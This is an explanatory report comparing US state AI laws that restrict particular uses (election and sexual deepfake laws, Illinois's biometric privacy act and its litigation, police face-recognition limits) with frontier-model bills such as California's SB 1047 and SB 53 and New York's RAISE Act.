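# US state AI laws: deepfake and biometric restrictions compared with the frontier-model bills

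## What is the difference between limiting a use and regulating a model?

Much of the binding law on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States comes from the states. Legislators in a large majority of them introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 (Bommasani, Singer et al., *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Many state laws are *use restrictions*, which forbid or set conditions on one application of a technology, whatever system a person uses for it, rather than regulating the technology itself. Illinois, for example, has required companies since 2008 to obtain consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and Minnesota punishes people who spread a faked video of a candidate close to an election.

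In 2024, state legislatures also began considering bills on *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models built with very large amounts of computing power. The best known are two California Senate bills, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) and SB 53 (signed in 2025), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act (signed in December 2025). These bills place duties on a model's developer before anyone has used the model harmfully.

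### A faked video and a dangerous model

Suppose that, two weeks before an election, a campaign posts a realistic video of the opposing candidate admitting to taking a bribe she never took. Minnesota's statute, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, applies to anyone who disseminates such a recording or agrees to do so. The company that made the software used to produce the video does not commit an offence merely by having made it. The statute defines a "deep fake" as any recording or image that would fool a reasonable person and whose production depended substantially on technical means, whether or not those means involved AI.

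The duty applies within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting has begun before a primary or general election. A prosecutor must prove that the person knew the video was a deepfake or was reckless about whether it was, that the depicted individual had not consented, and that the person meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. The ordinary penalty is up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A repeat offence within five years can bring five years in prison. A guilty candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or office. The depicted person, an injured candidate or a public attorney can ask a court to stop the video.

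Suppose a company has finished training a model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help a user make a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, and the company intends no harm. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would treat the company as a "large developer" if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Before deploying the model, the company would have to write a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*. The act defined this as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through certain crimes by a model acting on its own. Under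 SB 1047, a developer's first duties applied earlier, before training began (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, enrolled text, 2024).

New York's deployment clause did not require proof of what the company knew or intended. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. Nobody else could have sued under the act, because it created no *private right of action*, the right of an injured person to sue under a statute. SB 1047 listed factors for a related question, whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

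In the video case, the act has already happened, and the court must resolve a dispute about the defendant's state of mind. The model case requires a court to judge an estimate of something that may never happen, when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. This is probably much of the reason the model bills are so long. The test records, written protocols and incident reports they cover at length would have given an attorney general the evidence to enforce a prohibition.

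A restriction on use can apply to technology companies as well as individuals. In May 2026 Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of identifiable people. A commentator on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called the law unusual because it targets the technology provider, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) described it in a court filing as a prohibition on the tools themselves. It is still a use restriction because it bans one function and does not regulate the rest of the model.

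### The ladder of legal tools

A use restriction can be milder than a model bill. The table lists the tools available to legislatures, from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report information | SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Consent | Obtain the affected person's permission first | Illinois: face scans |
| Audit | Let an outsider check compliance | SB 1047: a yearly third-party audit from 2026 |
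| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent a harm | Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, as enacted |
| Conditional prohibition | Refrain from an act if a stated condition holds | SB 1047 and the first RAISE text: no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Outright ban | Refrain from the act altogether | Minnesota: nudification tools |

A single bill can use several of these at once, as SB 1047 did. Consent has no real counterpart in the frontier bills, because a person can agree to a scan of her own face but not on behalf of everyone a weapon might harm. A *transparency duty* requires disclosure without a safety standard set by the state. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each company decides what its framework contains but must then comply with what it has published.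 AGORA, a collection of AI laws, reproduces the bill's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The ladder ranks laws by strictness but not by breadth. Minnesota's outright ban on nudification affects one function of image software, while a duty of care over a general-purpose model could affect every product a developer builds on it. Counting "bans" across the states is therefore a poor way to judge how much each one burdens the industry.

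The "ban" in SB 1047 and the first RAISE text is a *deployment prohibition*, which barred a developer from releasing a model if the release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither bill limited the size of the model a developer could build. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), made this point expressly and added that the bill created no licensing regime. Some proposals for international agreements do set size limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computing, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

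### What 10^26 operations means

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The California and New York bills all set their threshold at more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a group of linked machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Running nonstop at that speed, the smallest such cluster would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A real cluster of that size would take longer because it would run well below its theoretical maximum.

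President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold in October 2023, requiring developers of models above it to notify the federal government (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

Legislators would like to measure danger, but no one can do that before a model exists. They use compute as a stand-in, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". A developer can estimate compute before training starts and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. But the Californian committee conceded in 2024 that a model at 10^25 might one day be capable of critical harm and that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Bommasani and colleagues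 advised against using training compute alone, partly because better algorithms achieve more with less computing and partly because the figure does not reflect how widely people use a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says compute should not decide whether a risk is acceptable. The state bills do not use it that way, since crossing 10^26 brings a model within the law's duties but does not by itself forbid anything.

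Regulators rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the American order nor the European act provided an independent technical way to check them. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. When the committee wrote in June 2024, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above it at two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Drafters narrowed the group with financial tests. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text also required a training cost of over $100 million, while SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

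### How a state bill becomes law

A California bill starts in its author's house, where committees hear witnesses and may amend the text before the whole house votes. The other house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first house for a vote on *concurrence in amendments*. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, but this rarely happens.

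SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months. It was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and passed the Assembly on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A week before the Assembly vote, amendments had turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, according to the California Legislature's analysis *SB 53* (2025). The Senate concurred by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the governor signed the bill on 29 September.

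Bills can change between votes, so a vote count means little unless one knows which version members voted on. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, but the Assembly then amended it for months before the final votes on 28 and 29 August 2024. The early margin is therefore poor evidence of support for the version the governor vetoed.

In New York, a governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes, known as a *chapter amendment*, in the next session. Until those changes take effect, the statute book contains text that the legislature has already agreed to replace. The RAISE Act passed the Senate almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, as IAPP reported, and became law on 19 December. The later amendment removed the prohibition on deployment. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the December text, including the prohibition,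 so someone who consults only that entry will misunderstand the law in force.

### Federal limits on state law

The First Amendment forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, and a faked political video is speech. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law in January 2026 because it regulated speech by subject matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*. Transparency duties raise a similar problem because they compel a company to speak. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold such duties when the required information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is modest.

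The commerce clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts also read it as barring state laws that discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. This matters when a state regulates a model sold in all fifty states. The first version of the RAISE Act covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that federal law preempted AB 2655, a California statute that would have required social media platforms to remove election deepfakes. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that he found a conflict with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on free speech. Congress can also preempt state law deliberately, and it was considering a measure to block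 state AI laws when the RAISE Act reached the governor.

### The precedent argument

Use restrictions came years before the frontier bills. According to the *precedent argument*, enacted prohibitions on AI uses make later prohibitions on dangerous models easier to pass. Legislators who have voted to forbid one application would find the next prohibition less strange, their staff could reuse definitions and enforcement clauses, and the groups that campaigned for the narrow law would know whom to contact. Bommasani and colleagues offer some general support for this idea, arguing mainly from the history of the internet that early policy choices create lasting path dependencies, but they do not apply it to this case.

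The opposite effect is also possible. After passing a deepfake law, legislators may feel they have dealt with AI. If a narrow law loses in court, they may be warier of a broad one. Or a ban on faked videos may have too little in common with a rule on model releases to affect it, since the two have different opponents and raise different legal questions.

Good evidence for the argument would be sponsors or committee members citing an earlier use restriction as a reason to support a frontier bill, drafters borrowing the restriction's operative language, or legislators saying that the restriction changed their vote. The case would be stronger if states with more use restrictions later enacted stronger model laws than otherwise similar states. Evidence against the argument would include states that passed many use restrictions but still rejected or removed a deployment prohibition, and frontier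 bills whose drafters took their concepts from elsewhere, such as the federal executive order or the companies' own safety policies.

Some apparent evidence about whether deepfake laws help or hinder frontier-model bills deserves little weight. The official digest of SB 1047 opens with existing Californian law on deepfakes, but such digests routinely describe related law, and the passage does not show that any legislator relied on it. The fact that a state passed a deepfake law before taking up a frontier bill is also weak evidence, because a legislature willing to regulate technology will tend to do both, even if the first law did nothing to help the second. The best evidence would come from the same legislators considering a largely unchanged model bill before and after their state enacted a use restriction.

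## How did biometric privacy laws pass, and what do they forbid?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is probably the most heavily litigated use restriction in the United States. It governs what private companies may do with bodily measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints and face scans. No legislator voted against it, and for several years hardly anyone sued under it. Police organisations, however, fought state limits on police face recognition, and within a few years California's had lapsed and Virginia had replaced its ban with a list of permitted uses.

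### The bankruptcy behind the Illinois act

In early 2008, shoppers at some American supermarkets could pay by pressing a finger on a scanner from Pay By Touch, a company that linked each fingerprint to the shopper's financial details. Senator Terry Link filed the Illinois bill that February, and its findings included the company as an example of the pilot schemes under way in the state, according to the Illinois General Assembly's published text.

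By the time the bill reached the House floor on 30 May, Pay By Touch had filed for bankruptcy and shut down its service, and a California court had approved the sale of its database. The sponsor, Representative Kathy Ryg, told members that thousands of customers of chains such as Jewel-Osco and Shell did not know what would happen to their fingerprints and financial data. According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), she added, "I know of no opposition to the legislation", and nobody asked her a question.

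The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 2400* (2008) records that the state's biometric privacy bill passed 58–0 in the Senate and 113–0 in the House, and that the Senate accepted the House's changes 42–0 in July. The governor signed the bill on 3 October. A civil liberties group ran the campaign for it, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2024).

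The unanimous House vote for BIPA is weaker evidence of members' views on the bill than it seems, because the House passed at least three other bills 113–0 in the same sitting, including one about the terms of office of a community college board. Members also argued about burdens on technology companies when they noticed them. That evening they had a long dispute over an electronics recycling bill that charged manufacturers a $5,000 registration fee, and one member asked whether the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, still opposed it. Nobody raised BIPA's damages clause, which would cost some companies vastly more.

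Amendments had also exempted several likely opponents. As introduced, the bill covered public agencies as well as companies. The House replaced the provisions on state and local government with a study committee. It exempted banks and other financial institutions that a federal privacy law already covered, and then government contractors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2400* also replaced the name of Pay By Touch with "finger-scan technologies".

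### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, along with any information based on them that a company uses to identify someone. According to its findings, these need special treatment because a person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The Act's definition excludes photographs, but federal judges in Illinois have held that it includes a scan of face geometry that a computer makes from a photograph. Those rulings made it possible to sue photo services.

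Under BIPA, for example, a restaurant that wants its staff to clock in by fingerprint must tell each worker in writing, before the first scan, that it is collecting the print, for what purpose and for how long. The worker must then sign a release, which since 2024 can be electronic. The employer may make signing a condition of the job, so a worker's consent is not always a free choice.

The restaurant must also publish a policy for destroying the prints. It has to destroy them once they have served the purpose it collected them for, or within three years of its last dealings with the worker, whichever comes first. Until then, it must protect them with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as its other sensitive data. It may share them only with the worker's consent or in a few cases listed in the law, such as to comply with a warrant or complete a payment the worker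 asked for.

BIPA allows companies to collect biometric data with consent, but it prohibits them from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from that data. The prohibition has no exception for consent.

Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A negligent company owes $1,000 for each violation, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. The $1,000 rises to $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. These amounts are liquidated damages, so the plaintiff need not prove a loss of that size. The winner can also recover lawyers' fees and obtain an injunction. The act does not assign enforcement to any state agency, leaving it entirely to private suits.

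### Texas, Washington and the missing right to sue

Texas's biometric law has been in its current place in the state code since 2009, and Washington passed one in 2017. Both address the same concern as BIPA but differ from it in ways that proved very important.

| | Illinois (2008) | Texas (2009) | Washington (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, hand and face geometry | The same kinds | Unique biological patterns, but not data generated from photographs or video |
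| Before collection | Written notice and signed release | Notice and consent, not necessarily written | Notice, or consent, or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Sale | Forbidden | Forbidden outside listed exceptions | Forbidden without consent, outside listed exceptions |
| Time limit | End of purpose or three years after last contact, whichever is first | Within a year after the purpose ends | As long as reasonably necessary |
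| Who can sue | The person affected | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Money at stake | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation | Penalties under the state's consumer protection law |

Washington's 2017 law excludes data generated from photographs, and therefore most commercial face recognition. A company could also comply with that law by giving notice alone, so it is closer to a disclosure requirement than to the consent law it appears to be. Texas loosened its biometric law in 2025 to let AI developers train models on biometric data, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a particular individual.

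Most states that passed laws later followed Texas and Washington in leaving enforcement to officials. Virginia and Colorado passed broad consumer privacy laws in 2021, which many states have since imitated. These laws require companies to get consent before processing biometric data for identification, but individuals cannot sue under them.

Fear of lawsuits like those in Illinois is the usual explanation for why other states did not let individuals sue under their biometric laws, and it fits later decisions better than early ones. It cannot explain Texas's law, which predates any significant suit under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). It is more plausible for Washington, because Facebook users had been suing in Illinois since 2015. By the 2020s, this fear was clearly affecting legislation. Vermont's governor vetoed a privacy bill in 2024 and gave its private right of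 action as one of his reasons, saying that it would make the state more hostile to business than any other. Companies could accept a consent rule that an attorney general might occasionally enforce, but they fought much harder against one that any customer's lawyer could enforce.

### How the Illinois act gained force

In the leading case, Six Flags took the thumbprint of a teenager, Alexander Rosenbach, for a season pass, and his mother Stacy sued because the company had not obtained the release that BIPA requires. She did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print. The Internet Association (2018), a trade body, argued in a brief that a plaintiff must show a "real injury" beyond the breach of the statute.

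In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person is "aggrieved," and can sue, if a company violates their rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, even if they suffer no further harm. A missing consent form was now enough for a lawsuit. Companies that fail to get the form from one person usually fail to get it from everyone, so the omission was also enough for a class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many.

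Facebook scanned faces in users' uploaded photos to suggest whom they might tag. It paid $650 million to settle the Illinois claims, and Google paid $100 million over a grouping tool in Google Photos (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2024). Together with TikTok, the companies paid more than $800 million (Lopez, Hasan and Cowley, *3rd Circ. Decision Sheds Light On BIPA Bank Exemption*, 2026).

The Clearview AI settlements show that BIPA could change a company's business as well as cost it money. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people from pictures of their faces. In 2022 it settled a suit by the ACLU by agreeing to keep its database from most private companies nationwide and, for five years, from all Illinois agencies, including the police. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the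 class received a claim to 23 per cent of the company, which the parties valued at about $52 million. A federal judge approved that deal in March 2025.

Texas took much longer to use its law. Its attorney general brought the first suit under it in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same tagging feature. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, but that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, and the share for biometrics is not publicly known.

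So large payments do not depend on private suits. But the Texas law went unused for thirteen years until an attorney general enforced it, and a smaller company could reasonably have expected that he never would. In Illinois, by contrast, defendants have included restaurants, a railway and a university.

### White Castle and the arithmetic of damages

BIPA left open whether a company that scans the same finger every day without consent violates the act once or every day. The answer mattered a great deal for time clocks, which scan the same workers repeatedly.

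Latrina Cothron, a White Castle restaurant manager, sued the company under BIPA over the fingerprint scans that staff used to access its computers. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose only once, in 2008, at her first scan after BIPA took effect. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, referred the question to the Illinois Supreme Court. In February 2023, that court held that a claim arises at every scan and every time the company transmits a scan to a third party, according to Justia's *Illinois Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

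The vote was 4–3. White Castle estimated that the case could involve 9,500 current and former workers and damages of more than $17 billion, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. At $1,000 a violation, $17 billion is 17 million violations, or about 1,790 for each worker. If a worker scanned a finger twice per shift and the system sent each scan to an outside company for checking, there would be four violations a shift. The worker would reach 1,790 after about 450 shifts, which is less than two years of full-time work. At $5,000 a violation, damages would reach the same total after about 90 shifts.

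The majority said that courts must apply clear statutory language even if the consequences are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise", as quoted in Restaurant Business' *White Castle says recent court decision could cost chain $17B*. Winston & Strawn's *Illinois Supreme Court Decision in White Castle* notes that the majority also called damages discretionary, so a trial judge could refuse an award that would destroy a business, and asked the legislature to review the statute. The $17 billion was therefore the defendant's calculation of its maximum liability, not a likely judgment. The figure still helped plaintiffs' lawyers in settlement talks, because a company has to take even a small chance of ruin seriously.

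By then BIPA had organised opponents, which it had lacked in 2008. The law firm Jackson Lewis described a coalition that asked the court to reconsider, including manufacturers, hospitals, retailers, truckers and insurers. The coalition's members employed about 2.9 million people in Illinois. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce put average legal fees at $11.5 million a lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Limit to accrual of biometric data privacy violation penalties a step away*. The Chamber is an interested party, and a few very large cases can greatly raise the average.

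Earlier bills to reduce the damages had all stalled, as Biometric Update's *BIPA one step closer to seeing its first major change* reported. This time the court's request gave legislators a reason to act, although business groups disagreed about the bill, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois Senate advances changes to biometric privacy law after business groups split* (2024). The amendment passed the Senate 46–13 and the House 81–30, and took effect on 2 August 2024.

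Under the amended act, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which the person can obtain "at most, one recovery". The same rule applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. One recovery for each of White Castle's 9,500 workers would total $9.5 million at $1,000 each, or $47.5 million at $5,000 each. If a court allowed one recovery for collecting and another for disclosing to a single outside company, the workers could claim at most $95 million, about 1/180 of White Castle's original estimate. The amendment did not change the duties to give notice and obtain a release.

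### BIPA litigation in 2026

The amendment had no provision on pending lawsuits. Federal trial judges ruled in three cases that it did not apply to such suits, and the Seventh Circuit combined those cases as *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. JD Supra's *BIPA Cases* noted that the question was important for companies sued before 2 August 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) lists a September 2025 brief in which its coalition urged the court to apply the amendment's limit to pending cases.

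On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment barring per-scan damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies to pending cases. Under Illinois law, a change to rights and duties normally applies only to the future, while a change to remedies also applies to pending cases. The court treated the amendment as a change to remedies because it altered only the damages section, as National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Reins in BIPA Exposure* explains. The plaintiffs argued that it wiped out thousands of claims they already had. The judges answered that plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a sum for each scan, because damages had always been discretionary, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Rules BIPA Liability-Limiting Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). They also read "at most" to mean that a plaintiff might receive less than the full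 amount, a reading that Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* welcomed on behalf of defendants.

The ruling is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and state courts do not have to follow it. *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (Wood, 2026) reported in July that lawyers still expected it to lower settlement amounts.

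It has not ended the litigation. Courts now spend much of their time on the 2008 exemptions. On 1 October 2026, Bilyk (2026) reported in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit* that potentially thousands of truck drivers could proceed with a class action against Union Pacific over fingerprint scans, despite the railway's attempt to use the exemption for government contractors. The Seventh Circuit also revived a suit over an eyewear company's "virtual try-on" tool because the trial judge had applied the health-care exemption without enough evidence, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*. The same court upheld a win for Samsung because owners of its phones and tablets had not plausibly alleged that the company held their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

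### Police face recognition

BIPA does not apply to the police because the House removed public agencies from the bill before the final vote. Legislators who later tried to limit police use of face recognition met the opposition that the Illinois sponsors had avoided. The technology compares an image, such as one from a shop's security camera, with a database of known faces and returns possible matches. Critics of police use objected that a wrong match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, and that constant scanning would let the state follow people not suspected of anything.

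California began narrowly with AB 1215, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2019. It barred police from running face recognition or other biometric surveillance on body-camera footage. The ACLU had helped the bill by running photographs of 120 state legislators through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 of them with people in a collection of arrest photographs. Police and sheriffs' organisations opposed the bill, arguing that it would deprive officers of a useful tool. The sponsor, Assemblymember Phil Ting, had wanted a permanent ban, but amendments limited it to three years, and it expired on 1 January 2023. Bills to extend or restore it failed in 2022 and 2023.

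Virginia went further in 2021. Its law barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it, though it did not cover the state police. The bill had wide bipartisan support, and police organisations gave it their full attention only after it had passed. The next year they supported a replacement, and from July 2022, one year after the ban took effect, local police could use the technology for a list of purposes that includes identifying a suspect. Under the new law, the software must correctly identify at least 98 per cent of people across all demographic groups in a federal test, officers may not use it to follow people in real time, and a match alone is not enough to justify an arrest.

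Vermont's 2020 law, like Virginia's, barred police from using face recognition until the legislature authorised it. In 2021 legislators made an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Maine's law, which included exceptions from the start, has barred most public officials from using face recognition since October 2021. Police investigating a serious crime can ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run a search if they have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in an image committed it. Police cannot run their own system, and anyone subjected to an unlawful face recognition search by an official can sue.

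The limits in Maine and Vermont lasted longer than those in California and Virginia. Severity does not explain the difference, since California's limit was the narrowest of the four and lapsed entirely. Because it had an expiry date, police organisations only had to block a new bill, while supporters had to win the whole argument again. In Illinois, by contrast, companies had to get a bill through both houses to change the law, and they got the damages changed only after sixteen years and a $17 billion estimate of liability.

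Virginia's ban had no expiry date, however, and it ended first. This was probably because it gave local detectives no lawful way, even in a murder case, to use a tool some of them had already tried, so a well-organised profession had a strong reason to seek a change the following year. Maine's detectives had a lawful route from the start, and Vermont opened one for the crime where refusal was hardest to defend. Four states are a small sample, and Virginia's politics had also shifted, with Republicans winning the governorship and the lower house in November 2021. But a Democrat, Senator Scott Surovell, sponsored the 2022 bill, and it had to pass a Senate that his party still controlled.

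## How did deepfake laws spread, and which survived in court?

Police groups got Virginia's legislature to replace its ban on face recognition. Opponents of deepfake laws have had more success in court, where federal judges have ruled against election-deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, mostly on free-speech grounds. Limits on sexual images have done better. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, and a federal judge has so far refused to block Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" tools.

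### From Texas to the New Hampshire robocall

In 2019, Texas passed the first law against election deepfakes. SB 751 made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California's AB 730, signed later that year, covered sound recordings and still images as well as video, and applied for 60 days before an election. It let candidates sue over fakes that carried no label disclosing the manipulation, but imposed no criminal penalties.

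Other states followed only in 2023. Minnesota made it a crime to use a deepfake to influence an election, and Washington required election ads with manipulated images or sound to carry a disclosure, according to MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws (Manipulated Media)*. In November, Michigan passed a package that included disclosure rules for political ads and recorded phone calls.

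Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Fourteen states enacted new rules on political deepfakes between January and July of that year, according to *States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The call probably sped up these bills, but legislators in New York, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Ohio had already introduced bills in 2023, as Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows. Members of both parties could imagine being the next target, and the Brennan Center remarked that legislators were "very focused on addressing deepfakes of themselves" and less concerned with AI's other dangers to democracy.

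The table sorts the states in Public Citizen's list, last updated on 15 June 2026, by the year each enacted its first election-deepfake law.

| Year | New states | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 5 |
| 2024 | 16 | 21 |
| 2025 | 7 | 28 |
| 2026, to mid-June | 5 | 33 |

The total includes Massachusetts, whose law expired after about ten weeks, and Hawaii, whose law a court struck down. Excluding them leaves 31. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also listed 31 in July 2026, but that figure includes laws that courts have blocked, so the two lists cannot match exactly.

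Public Citizen, which campaigns for these laws, says they all had bipartisan support. Republican legislatures in Texas, Idaho and Mississippi and Democratic ones in California, New York and Oregon have passed them. But the group gives no vote counts, and a few minority-party votes would be enough to make a bill bipartisan.

Some deepfake proposals did not become law. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state did not enact one until two years later. Virginia's governor vetoed two in March 2025. A Georgia bill passed both houses in 2025 but failed in January 2026, and Alaska's legislators removed the election provision from a broader bill before passing it. New York already had a law from 2024, but seven further proposals died there in June 2026 alone.

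### Bans, labels and who can sue

Most drafters chose to require a label on deceptive fakes rather than forbid them. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to state "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado also requires the disclosure in the file's metadata, along with the name of the AI tool and the time of creation. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas among the few states that forbid deceptive fakes even with a label.

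The other choices varied at least as much. The table compares four laws that matter in what follows.

| Law | Period covered | Labelled fakes | State of mind | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | 30 days before an election | Forbidden | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors |
| Minnesota (2023, amended 2024) | From 90 days before a nominating convention, and again once absentee voting starts | Forbidden | Knowledge or recklessness about the fake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Public attorneys, the depicted person, an injured candidate |
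| California AB 2839 (2024) | 120 days before an election and sometimes 60 days after | Allowed for satire, broadcasters and candidates' fakes of themselves | Knowledge and malice | The state and anyone who received the fake |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | February of an election year until the general election | Allowed | Recklessness | Officials, the depicted person, candidates, groups representing voters |

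Most states that restrict political deepfakes only for a set period before an election use 90 days. A limited period leaves ordinary political argument alone for much of the year and still covers the weeks when a victim has the least time to reply. Hawaii's period lasted about nine months, so its law lost much of that advantage.

An intent requirement protects someone who shares a fake in good faith, but it makes the law harder to enforce because a prosecutor must prove what the person meant to achieve. Many states protect satire by covering only media that would fool a reasonable person. A good parody in a cloned voice can still fool people, so some states add an express exemption for satire. California's exemption applied only if the satirist attached a label.

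Most of these laws target the person who distributes the fake. Hawaii's expressly exempted the developer of any technology used to make it, so it put no pressure on AI companies. California's AB 2655 was unusual because it required large online platforms to block some deceptive election content, label some of the rest, and give Californians a way to report what the platforms had missed. Candidates and officials could ask a court to order a platform to comply.

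### Sexual deepfakes and the companies behind them

Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law to fakes in 2019. The law already punished anyone who maliciously shared a nude image of another person to coerce, harass or intimidate them. The amendment added images that someone had altered or created to depict a recognisable person. California passed a law the same year allowing the person depicted to sue.

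Laws on sexually explicit deepfakes spread further than laws on election deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that the number of states with a law on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in that period, 42 concerned sexual material and 8 concerned political messages. By 9 January 2026, 46 states had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes and 28 had one on political deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

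The figure of 46 overstates how well these laws protect adults, because some cover only sexual images of children. Others cover only those of adults who did not consent. Eighteen states had passed both kinds.

The early laws punished the individual who made or shared an image. That helps little if the culprit is anonymous, or if a website can produce a fake nude from a school photograph in seconds, so legislators turned to the companies involved. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets a victim sue a business that knowingly helps someone create or spread sexual deepfakes. A firm that supplies a deepfake pornography site with services it needs to operate is presumed to be helping knowingly if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. City attorneys and other public prosecutors can sue too.

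At the end of 2025, MultiState expected 2026 bills to cover AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services. It also noted that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act now requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes posted without consent.

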